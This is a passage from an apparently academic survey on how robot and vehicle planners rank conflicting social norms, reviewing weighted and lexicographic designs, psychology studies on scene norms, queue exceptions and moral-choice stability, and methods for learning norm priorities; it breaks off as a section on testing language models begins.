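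Veer and colleagues' planner is faster than one that works with the ranking directly, which may have to solve 2^*N* optimisation problems for *N* rules, while theirs always solves two. It first picks the best of 7,776 rough paths and then improves it. In simulations it produced between seven and ten plans a second.

This works because the large rewards depend only on whether the car satisfies a rule, and the degree of compliance only breaks ties. If violations come in degrees and every difference matters, no finite weights can reproduce the ranking. If one plan is better by 0.001 on the top norm and worse by 1 on the norm below, the top norm's weight must be more than 1,000 times the lower norm's. If the difference on the top norm shrinks to 0.000001, its weight must be more than a million times the lower norm's.

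Weighting norms can produce bad trade-offs even when the weights are far apart. With Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights, a 0.4% chance of injuring a person carries an expected penalty of 0.004 × 40,000 = 160, which is less than the penalty of 200 for damage to the robot. The robot would therefore take that risk with a person to protect itself, and most owners would presumably object. Raising the weight on injuries lowers the risk the robot will accept, but never to zero. With a very large weight, the robot begins to act as if it ranked the norms lexicographically.

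Lexicographic orders rule out the exchange, which can look just as bad. In one of Censi and colleagues' experiments, the car cannot avoid hitting one of two oncoming vehicles. With a single rule against collisions, it swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake and hits the other vehicle at a lower speed. When a rule against at-fault collisions ranks above the rule against other collisions, the car stays in its lane and has a harder crash. A strict ranking would keep it there no matter how much harder the crash was.

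Even when the order changes with context, a lexicographic planner will accept any loss on a lower-ranked objective for a small gain on a higher-ranked one. In an example that Rustagi and colleagues use to motivate their model, a car in a construction zone should first avoid uneven surfaces, then protect pedestrians, and then save time. A car that followed this order literally would accept any increase in the risk to pedestrians for a slightly smoother ride. The designers surely do not want this, but a lexicographic order cannot express that one objective usually matters more than another, within reasonable limits.

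Mixed designs avoid some of these results. Rulebooks allow a weighted sum of rules of equal rank, so a designer can put injuries to people on their own level and trade comfort against punctuality on a lower one. If the designer also sets thresholds, the planner ignores small risks on the top level. The designer then has to choose the levels, the weights within them and the thresholds, and can get any of these wrong.

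Misjudging the context also affects the two designs differently. With weights, the kitchen order flips at *w* = 2.5, where both orders have the same weighted total, 17.5. If the weight varies smoothly with the child's distance, a small error in judging that distance may lead the robot to choose the wrong order, but that order will be almost as good as the right one. With a separate lexicographic ranking for each context, an error of a few centimetres near the boundary between contexts can replace the whole ranking. A norm that came first may then come last, and the planner has no measure of how much worse the resulting plan is.

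## Experiments on the norms people apply and the exceptions they accept

The designers of the planners described so far chose the norms, weights and rankings themselves. A robot in a real home or hospital would need values that match what the people there expect. Psychologists have begun to measure which norms come to mind in a given place and which exceptions people accept.

### Norms that a scene brings to mind

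Two early lines of research suggest that surroundings alone can activate a norm. According to the brief summary in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1990) found that garbage on the floor triggers the norm against littering, and Henk Aarts and Ap Dijksterhuis (2003) found that the sight of a library triggers the norm of being quiet.

*Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) cites the library study for the idea that people behind a bookshelf keep quiet even when nobody else is around. It mentions no replication of that study. The paper's own experiments don't replicate it either, because they record which norms people report, not how much noise people make.

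In the first experiment, 119 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each looked at four of eight pictures, which showed a vegetable harvest, a jogging path, a restaurant, a public restroom, a cave, a beach, a boardroom and a library. A sentence before each picture gave the participant a role, such as farm worker, because a waiter and a customer face different norms in the same restaurant. Participants then had 60 seconds to type their answers. Some listed what you are supposed to do there (prescriptions), some what you are allowed to do (permissions) and some what you are not allowed to do (prohibitions).

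In the study by Malle and colleagues, two coders grouped answers that meant the same, such as "be quiet" and "don't talk". The study measured agreement on a norm as the share of participants who named it for a scene. It measured overlap between two scenes by counting how many norms were among the ten most common for both.

The second experiment tested recognition. The 322 participants who remained after exclusions again saw four pictures each. For each picture, they judged 14 actions, one at a time, by pressing a key for yes or no to a question such as "Are you supposed to do this here?" People in the first experiment had often named seven of the actions for that scene, and the other seven came from different scenes.

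| Measure | Prescriptions | Permissions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms named per scene | 6.37 | 7.03 | 4.95 |
| Average agreement on the top ten norms | 37% | 38% | 27% |
| Top-ten norms that appeared for one scene only | 87.5% | 82.5% | 48.8% |
| "Yes" to norms from the same scene | 95% | 98% | 83% |
| "Yes" to norms from other scenes | 51% | 65% | 68% |
| Time to say "yes", same scene | 1.09 s | 1.10 s | 1.52 s |
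| Time to say "yes", other scenes | 1.33 s | 1.32 s | 1.37 s |

People named fewer prohibitions than prescriptions, agreed on them less and took longer to recognise them. Malle and colleagues think this is because a scene brings its prescriptions to mind at once, while a prohibition comes to mind only when someone considers the action. Nobody at a beach needs to think about the prohibition on murder, but some beaches allow nudity and a visitor might consider it.

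People were also slower with "forbidden", which contains no negation, than with any wording for prescriptions and permissions. A follow-up with about 120 people per type of norm found the same shortage of prohibitions when it asked what was forbidden. The extra time it takes to process the negation in "not allowed" therefore does not seem to explain the results. The researchers cannot explain why people recognised a scene's own prohibitions more slowly than those from other scenes. The two speeds were equal in a replication with new scenes, which was still under way when they wrote.

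Norms are less tied to their scenes than the overlap figures from the first experiment suggest. Hardly any prescription made the top ten for two scenes, but in the second experiment people accepted about half of the prescriptions from other scenes. A norm can hold in a place without coming to mind there, so a designer who wrote activation conditions from the typed lists would switch many norms off too early.

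Eight scenes is also a small sample, and the scenes differ a lot from each other. Pictures of eight kinds of restaurant would presumably have shown more overlap. Malle and colleagues add that dangerous places may bring more prohibitions to mind, and a kitchen with a fire and a child in it is such a place.

If they are right about the two types of norm, a robot could also handle the two types differently. Checking every possible action against every prohibition could take far too much computation. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* suggests that the robot plan mainly from the prescriptions for its context, which are few and safe to pursue, and ask a person when a goal is not among them. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, propose using the two tasks to collect a first list of norms for a robot's workplace.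 The robot's software would then propose actions in a kind of game, and people would correct it before the robot went into service.

### Belief intervals

The answers in such experiments are never unanimous, so a robot that learns from them needs a way to record uncertainty. *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) gives each norm an interval between two numbers, α and β. It uses the answers about permissions from a recognition experiment with the same task and number of recruits (360) as the one in the 2021 paper. The two are probably the same experiment, so the 2017 paper's data do not count as independent support.

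The intervals come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence. The lower number, α, is the strength of the evidence that the norm holds. The upper number, β, is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it does not. To illustrate, Sarathy and colleagues give "be quiet in the library" an interval of [0.9, 1] and "do not talk in the library" an interval of [0.3, 0.6]. An agent with no evidence about a norm gives it an interval of [0, 1].

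The program reads one participant's answers at a time and updates both ends of each interval:

α_new = p₁ × α_old + p₂ × α_answer
β_new = p₁ × β_old + p₂ × β_answer

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1 and determine how much the old belief counts against the new answer. After a clear "yes", α_answer and β_answer are both 1, and after a clear "no" they are both 0. Either way, the gap between α and β shrinks to p₁ times its previous size. The width of the interval therefore reflects how many answers the program has read, while its position reflects how far people agree. The interval distinguishes an even split from a case where nobody has been asked, whereas a single probability of 0.5 could mean either.

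In a companion paper, *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle simulate two agents that walk from a library into a boardroom and learn what is permitted in each. One agent always knows which room it is in, while the other is unsure near the doorway and counts what it observes there towards both rooms.

| Action | People who said it was permitted | Agent that knows the room | Agent unsure at the doorway |
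|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 42% | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
| Walking in the library | 91% | 0.57 to 0.94 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.33 to 0.55 |
| Using computers in the boardroom | No data | 0 to 1 | 0.13 to 0.99 |

The unsure agent becomes too permissive about talking in the library because everyone accepted talking in the boardroom. Similarly, it becomes too strict about walking in the library. Its intervals are also narrower in the first three rows because it has counted more observations for each room, so it is more confident than the other agent despite being further from the truth. The method has a setting for how reliable each observation is, including whether the agent identified the context correctly, but this did not prevent the error in this simulation.

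These intervals cannot rank norms by importance. Everyone may agree that library users should push in their chairs and that they should not start fires, so both norms would have intervals close to 1. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* treats importance as a separate quantity called normative demand. English has graded terms for it, from "suggested" to "required" and from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and in preliminary research people largely agreed on the order of these terms. But participants in the scene experiments never had to break one norm to keep another, so their answers provide evidence about activation but little about priority.

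### When people accept cutting in line

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied when people accept exceptions to the norm against cutting in line. They wrote 25 short stories in which someone wants to skip a queue, with twelve set at a deli, seven outside a bathroom and six at airport security. They recruited 407 people on Mechanical Turk and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant was assigned one place and answered yes or no to whether cutting in line was acceptable.

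The stories vary in how long the person would hold up the queue, how much that person and the people waiting would gain, and how often the situation is likely to arise. The researchers also noted whether the person wanted the queue's main service, such as buying something at the deli, and whether the person had already waited once.

| Person at the deli | Wants the main service | Has already waited |
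|---|---|---|
| Dropped a spoon and needs another | No | Yes |
| Wants to buy another soda | Yes | Yes |
| Has diabetes and urgently needs sugar | Yes | No |
| Has come to repair the oven and has questions | No | No |

Participants also rated how much better or worse off people would be, including the person cutting in and the first, middle and last people in the queue, on a scale from −50 to +50. Another question was about what would happen if everyone in the same situation cut in line. Philosophers call this universalisation, and Awad and colleagues use it to measure whether people could agree to a general exception.

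Universalisation ratings had the strongest relation to the yes-or-no judgements. Ratings of harm to the people waiting were also related to the judgements, but ratings of benefit to the person cutting in seemed unrelated. Judgements about the airport differed from those about the other two places, but the airport itself may not be the cause, because each place had its own list of reasons for cutting in.

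Awad and colleagues conclude that people work out consequences and possible agreements when they decide whether to make an exception. The judgement could also shape the ratings, since someone who already disapproves of queue-jumping may rate its effects as worse. The researchers found that asking for the ratings first made no difference for any of the 25 stories, and they suggest that people had already weighed the effects before being asked. But the order would also make no difference if people judged by a rule and never considered the effects.

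### A model with two routes to a judgement

Awad and colleagues extend the conditional preference network (CP-net), a diagram of preferences that depend on other facts, such as "I prefer red wine to white if meat is served". A CP-net contains only things one can have preferences about. People in a queue don't choose its setting, such as an airport, so Awad and colleagues add scenario and evaluation variables to the preference variables and call the result a SEP-net.

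Scenario variables describe the situation, here the place and the reason for cutting in line. Evaluation variables hold estimates of the effects, such as how much worse off the last person would be. The preference variable is the judgement. It can depend on the evaluations, which represents slow, deliberate thinking, or directly on the scenario, which represents quick rule-following. In one example, John never lets anyone cut in line at an airport, whatever the effects. Elsewhere he allows it if he is on time and refuses if he is late.

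One version of the model sorts the evaluation ratings into four bands. For each combination of bands and scenario, it predicts the most common judgement in the training data. A second version uses a support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for separating two classes, to predict the evaluations. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) report the results in a short summary, also called *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*. They trained each method on four fifths of the answers and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every fifth.

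| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SEP-net with a table | 78.7% |
| XGBoost, a combination of decision trees | 78.7% |
| SEP-net with SVMs | 78.3% |
| Random forest, another combination of decision trees | 76.5% |
| Vorace, a combination of neural networks | 71.7% |
| Single SVM | 71.2% |

In the abstract of the journal version, which has the same title, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) claim that the model captures people's judgements more accurately than standard methods. In the 2025 figures, the model only equals the best of those methods, though it trains faster (22 milliseconds against 109 for XGBoost) and a designer can read its table directly. Because a general-purpose method with no theory of moral thinking did just as well, the model's accuracy is not evidence that people think in the way the diagram describes.

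An accuracy of 79% is also hard to judge on its own. If half of the participants accept a certain exception, a model that knows only the story cannot predict more than half of their answers to it. The table covers only 25 reasons for cutting in, so someone would have to supply evaluations for any new reason before the slow route could produce a judgement.

### Norms that do not apply and norms that are outweighed

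The customer who needs a spoon may not have to queue because the norm covers only people who want to buy something, in which case it is not activated. The customer with diabetes who needs sugar does want to buy something, so the norm is activated, but the need for sugar takes priority.

Awad and colleagues tried to tell these apart by the pattern of answers. If the norm simply did not apply to customers who want something other than the main service, nearly everyone would let those customers go ahead and stop the rest. But acceptance varied by degrees for both kinds of customer, so the researchers infer that people do more than check whether the norm applies.

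Each answer was only yes or no, however, so the degrees appear only when many people's answers are combined. If, for example, 60% of participants would let the oven technician go first, all the participants may have weighed the delay against the repair and reached different conclusions. Or 60% may think the norm covers only purchases, while 40% think it covers any request to the cashier, without anyone weighing the delay against the repair. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that people may interpret the main service differently. Comparing each person's answers across the stories would show whether a single rule could explain them.

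The model does not settle the question either, because its output is "yes" in both cases. A planner must distinguish the two cases because an outweighed norm can still decide between plans that are otherwise equal. If a second till has no queue and is just as quick, a robot fetching the sugar should go there, but a robot fetching the spoon has no reason to prefer either till.

Ross held that a person who breaks a promise for good reason still owes some amends. This suggests a better test, which is to ask participants whether the person who cuts in should apologise to the people waiting. If they expected an apology for the sugar but not for the spoon, that would suggest that only the first case involves an outweighed norm. Politeness might lead them to expect an apology in both cases, so the difference between the two answers would be more informative than either answer alone.

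### The same questions in ten sessions

The queue study asked each person each question only once, so it cannot show whether a 60 to 40 split arises because people hold opposite views or because they keep changing their minds. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) examined this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* using a different moral choice: which of two patients should receive the only available kidney.

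They ran two studies on Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came back in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers changed the sides on which the two patients appeared and the order of their features, so that people would be less likely to notice. They had designed three of the repeated pairs to be easy and three to be controversial. One of the controversial pairs in the second study was this:

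| Feature | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly working hours after the transplant | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

A participant's stability on a pair is the share of times they made their own more common choice, so the lowest possible score is 50%. For the pair above, participants chose patient A in 52.9% of all answers, and their average stability was 86.4%. On the other two controversial pairs in the second study, average stability was 85.8% and 87.9%. In the first study, only one pair proved truly controversial, with a stability of 89.7%. On the easy pairs, participants made their usual choice about 99% of the time.

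In controversial cases, between 10% and 15% of answers departed from the person's usual choice. Two answers from the same person to the same case differ more often than that. If someone chooses one patient 86% of the time and each choice is independent, two of their answers will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Only five of the 52 people analysed in the second study chose the same patient every time in each of the six repeated pairs.

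People seem to waver when the choice is close for them, and haste does not seem to be the cause. On each controversial pair in the second study, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. For the pair in the table, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and added up a score for each patient. The closer the two patients' scores were, the less stable the person's answers tended to be.

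In another test, the researchers trained a separate model on each session's answers and compared the models' choices for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models of the same person in different sessions agreed on 79.6% of choices, compared with 73.4% for models of different people. Some of the disagreement between sessions arises because 60 answers are too few to train an accurate model. To measure this effect, the researchers generated consistent answers that followed a strict lexicographic ordering, with waiting time first. Models trained on different sessions of these answers agreed on 88.6% of choices. The gap of nine percentage points between 88.6% and 79.6% suggests that people decided somewhat differently from one session to the next.

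### Rankings from a single survey

Suppose a designer wants to rank five norms and asks someone to compare each of the ten pairs once. If every comparison were a close call with a stability of 86%, the chance that all ten answers matched the person's usual choices would be 0.86¹⁰, or about 22%. Most pairs in a real list would be easier to compare. But a planner with a lexicographic ordering treats narrow and overwhelming preferences alike, so one uncharacteristic answer about a close pair can reverse the order of two norms.

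Designers cannot avoid the problem by asking only easy questions. In the kitchen example of the previous section, the best order of actions changed when the penalty for leaving a child in the room passed 2.5. Anyone can say what to do about a child beside the flames, but that answer hardly narrows down where the order should change. Answers about cases close to that point would narrow it down, but people are likely to waver on those cases.

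When a person uses weights to decide, a wrong choice in a close case is only slightly worse by their own standards than the right one. Boerstler and colleagues point out that this reassures only the person deciding, because the patients still care who gets the kidney.

They recommend asking the same people again at different times when a decision is grave and the questions are hard. If people's answers about which of two norms takes priority keep changing, a designer could leave the two unranked, as a rulebook allows. Pooling many people's answers would reduce the effect of individual wavering, but it can also hide a settled minority view. Answers on the pair in the table were almost evenly split, so the majority for patient A could easily disappear in another survey.

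The exact rates may not carry over to other norms. The studies analysed only 19 and 52 people, mostly in the United States, and all of them had answered at least half of the questions. Those who dropped out may have been less careful, so the true rate of changed answers may be higher. Nobody repeated the questions about queues or scenes in this way. However, an earlier study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, which Boerstler and colleagues cite, found that 8% to 20% of participants changed their answer in dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, which is a similar rate.

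### Answers and conduct

All of these experiments record what people say should happen. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* gives figures from 94% down to 21% for how many people follow a norm, but these are the shares of participants who mentioned the norm when they saw a scene. People may often break a norm they mention, or forget to list one they follow automatically.

A vignette also removes much of what makes a real decision difficult. Participants read that the customer has diabetes and urgently needs sugar, whereas people in a real queue only hear a stranger claim this, and they may be hungry and late for work. Participants in the kidney studies also had nothing at stake, and Boerstler and colleagues think doctors or patients might have answered differently. The answers can show which features people consider relevant when the facts are certain and someone else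 bears the consequences. Researchers would have to observe real queues to learn whether the same people would let the stranger through.

For some purposes, people's answers are a better guide than their conduct. Many drivers break the speed limit but might object to a robot car that did the same, so a designer who copied their conduct could reproduce behaviour they disapprove of. However, the vignettes about queues and the pictures of everyday scenes concern human beings, and people may expect something different from a machine. A survey in two countries, described in a later section, therefore asked about domestic robots directly.

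## Learning priorities from ratings, comparisons and behaviour

Few designers could fill in the function π(*n*, *c*) by hand, because it needs a priority for every norm in every context. A system can instead learn the priorities from people, who can rate how important a norm is in a described scene, choose between two completed courses of action, act while a program records them, or correct a robot that has just done the wrong thing. Each kind of data can fit several rankings equally well, even when those rankings would lead a planner to act very differently.

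### Ratings and the context tree

Krishnamoorthy's planner looks up its norms in what he calls a context tree. He learns the tree from a survey that gives each class of norm a priority from 1 to 7 in each scenario. Eleven features describe each scenario, including the location, the robot's task and the people present.

The context tree is a regression tree, which sorts scenarios by one feature at a time and predicts the average rating of the scenarios that end up in the same branch. The error in a branch is

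L = Σ_*i* Σ_*j* (*y*_*ij* − *ȳ*_*j*)²

where *y*_*ij* is the rating of norm class *j* in scenario *i*, and *ȳ*_*j* is the average rating of that class in the branch. At each step, the program chooses the split that leaves the smallest total error.

Suppose that a small survey about the kitchen produced these ratings:

| Scenario | Put out the fire | Keep the child safe |
|---|---|---|
| Fire, child near the stove | 5 | 7 |
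| Fire, child at the window | 7 | 3 |
| No fire, child near the stove | 1 | 5 |
| No fire, child at the window | 1 | 1 |

With all four scenarios in one branch, the error is 47. Splitting them by the child's position reduces it to 30, and splitting them by whether there is a fire reduces it to 18. The tree therefore splits on the fire first, then on the child's position, which removes the remaining error.

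One tree predicts the ratings of all the norm classes, so features that affect many norms tend to come early. A feature that strongly affects only one norm may come late or not at all. In the survey data, the first split was on danger. When there was little or no danger, the next split was on the robot's goal. When there was danger, the next split was on location, followed by whether there was an emergency (in private rooms such as bedrooms) or what sort of person was present (in places such as hallways and pavements). This order depends on the scenarios in the survey, and another feature might have come first if few of them had been dangerous.

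The program also stores the average ratings at each intermediate point in the tree. It uses them when the robot cannot observe the next feature or has no time to check it. In the small example, a robot that sees the fire but does not know where the child is would use the averages for the two fire scenarios, which are 6 for the fire norm and 5 for the child norm. So it would fight the fire first, even though the child might be next to the stove.

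The program first uses the predicted priorities to settle conflicts. It then compares each priority with a threshold and treats the norm as active only if the priority is high enough. The child norm has a rating of 3 when the child is at the window, so a threshold of 4 would make it inactive, and the robot might leave the child in the smoke. A threshold of 2 would keep the norm active.

Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem, because a low rating, like the yes-or-no answers in the queue study, does not show whether a norm is inactive or only outweighed. Someone who gives bedroom privacy a 2 during a fire could mean either. Researchers could separate the two by asking participants whether the norm applies before asking how important it is.

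Krishnamoorthy's thesis does not report how accurately the tree predicts ratings it was not fitted to. Its performance tests measure only memory and search time, using scenarios built from random combinations of propositions. The tree needed orders of magnitude less of both than a plain table of scenarios. The thesis also demonstrates the method on four household scenes in Minecraft. For these, Krishnamoorthy told the learning program to treat the robot's task and location as the most informative features, although danger had come first in the survey data.

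A tree that keeps splitting until every scenario has its own branch reproduces all its ratings exactly, as in the kitchen example, so a close fit is not evidence that a tree predicts new ratings well. A better test would be to set aside a fifth of the scenarios, predict their ratings, and count how often the predicted order of two norms matches the order people gave.

Even accurate predictions would not be enough to set priorities between norms. Respondents rate each norm separately, so they never say which of two norms should give way. Averaging their ratings can also produce an order that most of them reject. Suppose two people rate norm A at 4 and norm B at 3, while a third rates A at 1 and B at 7. B ranks higher, with an average of 4.33 against 3 for A, although two of the three people put A first. Finally, if one norm is rated 7 and another 5, the ratings don't show how many violations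 of the second would be as bad as one violation of the first. A planner that uses weights needs that number.

### Comparisons between driving trajectories

Asking people to choose between two outcomes avoids differences in how they use a rating scale. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) uses such choices to adjust the order of rules in a rulebook for self-driving cars. Its 19 rules could be put in more than 10^35 orders if some pairs may stay unranked, so the paper sorts them into seven groups, such as safety-critical rules, road compliance and passenger comfort, and ranks whole groups against each other. The order of the groups can depend on the context. For example, progress might rank above road compliance for an ambulance on duty, which could then drive against the traffic.

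The human choices come from an existing dataset, Reasonable Crowd, which has 92 traffic scenarios with several possible trajectories in each. Annotators compared the trajectories in pairs. For one pair, eight preferred the first and two preferred the second. Chang and colleagues convert these counts into one consensus preference per pair with a Bradley–Terry model, which scores each trajectory based on how often people prefer it to others.

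They do not report the total number of labels, but we can estimate the maximum number of pairs from one of their tests. Redefining a single rule changed 69 of the rulebook's choices and lowered its agreement with people by 2.02 percentage points. If every pair counts equally, there are at most about 3,400 pairs (69/0.0202).

The algorithm starts with a default order of the groups and measures how often the rulebook agrees with the consensus. It tries swapping each pair of groups, keeps the swap that raises agreement most, and repeats this until no swap helps. A more conservative version swaps only adjacent groups. The dataset was unsuitable for testing progress and comfort, so five groups remained.

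| Method | Agreement with the human consensus |
|---|---|
| Earlier rulebook with a decision tree | 78.4% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% |
| Default order | 80.9% |
| Default order with tuned rule parameters | 81.8% |
| Random forest | 82.3% |
| Separate order for each scenario, adjacent swaps only | 85.08% |
| Separate order for each scenario, any swaps | 85.97% |

The default order did well considering that Chang and colleagues designed it without using the dataset. They take the further gain from using a separate order for each scenario as confirmation that people's priorities depend on context. But they kept the safety-critical group at the top and reordered the other four, which gives 24 possible orders per scenario, including the default. Choosing the order that best agrees with a set of comparisons can never lower agreement on those same comparisons, and it will usually raise it somewhat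 even if the differences between scenarios are just noise. Chang and colleagues tuned the rule parameters on one part of the data and tested them on another, but they mention no such split for the orders. The gain of about five points therefore probably overestimates how much separate orders would help with new comparisons.

They attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differences between people, since the median annotator agreed with the pooled preference only about 84% of the time. A model can exceed that rate because pooling cancels out many individual quirks. The rulebooks with separate orders do exceed it.

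In one scenario, several pedestrians walk close to the car. The default rulebook ranks changing lanes or swerving to give them more room above staying on course, but most annotators wanted the car to stay on course. The algorithm matched their choices by ranking predictable driving above keeping a distance. Chang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people don't blame the car when the pedestrians come too close to it. If so, the order of the rules could stay the same, and the designer should change the clearance rule to ignore violations caused by others. The two corrections give the same result in this scenario, but they would differ if the car itself were about to pass too close to someone.

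In another test, Chang and colleagues changed how the rulebook decides whether another vehicle is ahead of the car or beside it. This changed only 23 of the rulebook's choices, but in 251 cases a different rule decided the choice. Two rulebooks can therefore agree with people almost equally often while making many of their choices for different reasons.

### Weights inferred from behaviour

Priorities can also be inferred from what people do. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner for weighted norms uses the weights to produce behaviour. Their inverse norm conflict resolution method reverses this, looking for weights that would explain observed behaviour. *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) describes how it works.

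The inputs are recorded sequences of states and actions and a list of norms in temporal logic. For a given set of weights, the algorithm computes the policy with the lowest expected penalty and compares it with the observed policy. It measures the difference with relative entropy, which is zero when both policies give every action the same probability. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference and repeats.

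This can reveal the ranking of two norms only if they sometimes conflict. Suppose a person carries parcels to the study and follows two norms, not to disturb a sleeper in the bedroom and not to walk on a wet kitchen floor. The person can also take an empty, dry corridor. The table gives each route's penalty under two opposite sets of weights, with one step of violation in each room.

| Weights | Corridor | Bedroom | Kitchen |
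|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper 1, floor 100 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Sleeper 100, floor 1 | 0 | 100 | 1 |

The corridor is best under both sets of weights, so someone who follows these norms will take it every day, and we could not tell from a thousand recordings which norm matters more to them. If they sometimes broke a norm by accident, we might be able to infer their priorities, but only by assuming that people break important norms by accident less often.

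If something blocks the corridor and the person goes through the kitchen, the sleeper must have a higher weight than the floor. The choice doesn't show how much higher, since weights of 2 and 1 predict the same route as weights of 200 and 1. Estimating the ratio requires conflicts of different sizes. Suppose the person crosses the kitchen when that takes three steps on the wet floor, but when it would take five, goes through the bedroom, which involves one step of violation. Ignoring discounting, the sleeper's weight is then between three and five times the floor's. If the person chose the kitchen no matter how far the water had spread, the behaviour would fit a lexicographic ordering and a very large weight equally well.

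Conflicts also make norms harder to identify, because behaviour may be a compromise between several norms. Someone who crosses the wet floor every night to avoid the bedroom appears to have no norm about wet floors. Another of Kasenberg's algorithms tries to identify norms by searching for simple formulas that people violate less than an agent acting at random would. The comparison with a random agent excludes statements like "never walk through a wall", which a random agent also obeys. In several simple test domains, this algorithm found norms that explained the observed behaviour.

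Kasenberg left combining the two algorithms for future work, so someone has to list the norms before the method for finding weights can be used. His summary reports no test results for that method.

The method returns a single weight for each norm, which is a problem if priorities depend on context. In the kitchen, no single weight for the child norm gives the right order both near the stove and at the window. If the algorithm learned from a person who acted correctly in both situations, any weight it returned would conflict with what the person did in one of them.

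If the contexts are known, a designer could sort the recordings by context and infer separate weights for each. Rustagi and colleagues' Bayesian method uses demonstrations to infer which context applies, but it needs the order of objectives in each context as an input, which is what the designer is trying to learn from the recordings.

### Verdicts and corrections

A person who judges particular cases can also say what a robot should have done. In an early method of this kind, Anderson and Anderson's *GenEth*, a program works out ethical principles through a dialogue with ethicists, who describe dilemmas and give their verdicts. The program uses inductive logic programming, which searches for a general logical rule that fits a set of examples. The resulting principle must give the right verdict in every case the ethicists supplied and be no more specific than that requires.

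A care robot may have to decide whether to notify the overseer when a patient refuses to take medicine on time. Suppose ethicists say no if the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and yes if missing it would cause serious harm. The program could infer that the duty to prevent harm outranks the patient's autonomy when the harm is serious. But both verdicts also fit a principle that sets the threshold at moderate harm, so the program would need a verdict on a case of moderate harm to choose between the two principles.

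In a test, ethicists agreed with the system's judgement on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%. A principle has to fit every case, so if two cases with the same description receive opposite verdicts, the ethicists have to change a verdict or identify a relevant difference that the descriptions left out. This makes the method better suited to questions on which ethicists mostly agree, and Anderson and Anderson argue that a consensus of ethicists should determine a machine's principles.

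An agent can also learn from corrections while it works. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposed an agent with a set of Horty's defaults, which it revises when a "moral judge" accuses it of violating an obligation. Dargasz built a prototype and tested it in a simulated world where a robot delivers a parcel across a narrow bridge. If the robot bumps into someone on the bridge, that person may fall into the river. People in the water drown unless the robot rescues them in time.

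The agent starts with no defaults and no ranking. At each step it receives a list of morally relevant facts, such as "there is a person in the water", and works out which of its defaults apply. If these include a moral task, such as a rescue, a neural network trained for that task takes control. If they include only prohibitions, the agent rules out actions likely to violate them and chooses the remaining action that most helps the delivery. When the ranking does not settle a conflict, the agent picks one of the acceptable scenarios at random.

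Suppose someone on the bridge is blocking the way to a person in the water. The agent already has a default against pushing people and another for rescuing them, but no ranking between the two. It happens to choose the ban on pushing, so it steps aside and carries on with the delivery. The judge replies with the obligation the agent should have followed (rescue the person) and the fact that supports it (someone is in the water). The agent would add this default if it didn't already have it. Here it only has to rank the default above every default in the scenario it acted on, so next time it will push past the person on the bridge.

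Ross would probably have objected, because he thought the duty not to injure others normally outweighs the duty to help them. The agent learns the judge's priorities even if they are wrong.

A correction contains a reason, unlike the choices between driving trajectories, but the agent can still infer too much from it. If the agent was also following a norm to keep quiet on the bridge, after the correction it ranks the rescue above quietness too, although the judge did not mention noise. The agent learns nothing when it picks the right default by chance, because the judge does not correct it, and it has to guess again the next time. With two equally likely choices, the probability that it still has no ranking after five such decisions is 1/2⁵, or about 3%.

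Dargasz reports that in initial tests the prototype learned its reasons from the judge's feedback and acted on them. But the judge was a program that followed fixed rules, and the kidney studies showed that people are less consistent.

Inconsistent feedback could do lasting damage, because the published algorithm adds rankings but never removes any. Even a consistent judge could cause this problem if the right order depends on a fact missing from the agent's list. Suppose a kitchen robot's list includes only "there is a fire" and "there is a child in the room". One day the child is near the stove, the robot fights the fire, and the judge says it should have led the child out. The robot ranks the default for leading the child out above the default for fighting the fire. The next day the child is at the window, the robot leads the child out first, and the judge says it should have fought the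 fire first. The robot adds the opposite ranking, so each default now outranks the other.

Under Horty's test, each default then defeats the other, so the only acceptable scenario contains neither. The robot would ignore both the child and the fire and carry on with its ordinary task. Further corrections to the same two defaults would not help, because a correction ranks the neglected default above those the robot acted on, and here it acted on none.

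The problem does not arise if the list includes "the child is close to the fire" and the judge gives that as the reason on the first day. The robot then learns a separate default for a child in danger and ranks it above the fire default. On the second day, it can rank the fire default above the general one about children without contradicting anything it has learned. But the robot can only learn reasons on its list of facts, so the designer still has to anticipate that the distance between the child and the fire will matter.

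## Tests of language models on unstated norms

The agents in the previous section could learn only from facts that a designer had listed. A language model, which is a program trained on huge amounts of text, doesn't need such a list. If it accepts images, it can produce a plan from a picture of a room, a goal in plain English and a set of available actions. Because nobody writes an activation condition for it, the model has to detect from the scene that a norm applies and then change the plan to suit.

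A model may answer questions about a norm correctly and still produce a plan that breaks it. Researchers therefore compare what models do with and without a reminder of the norm.

### Noticing that a norm applies

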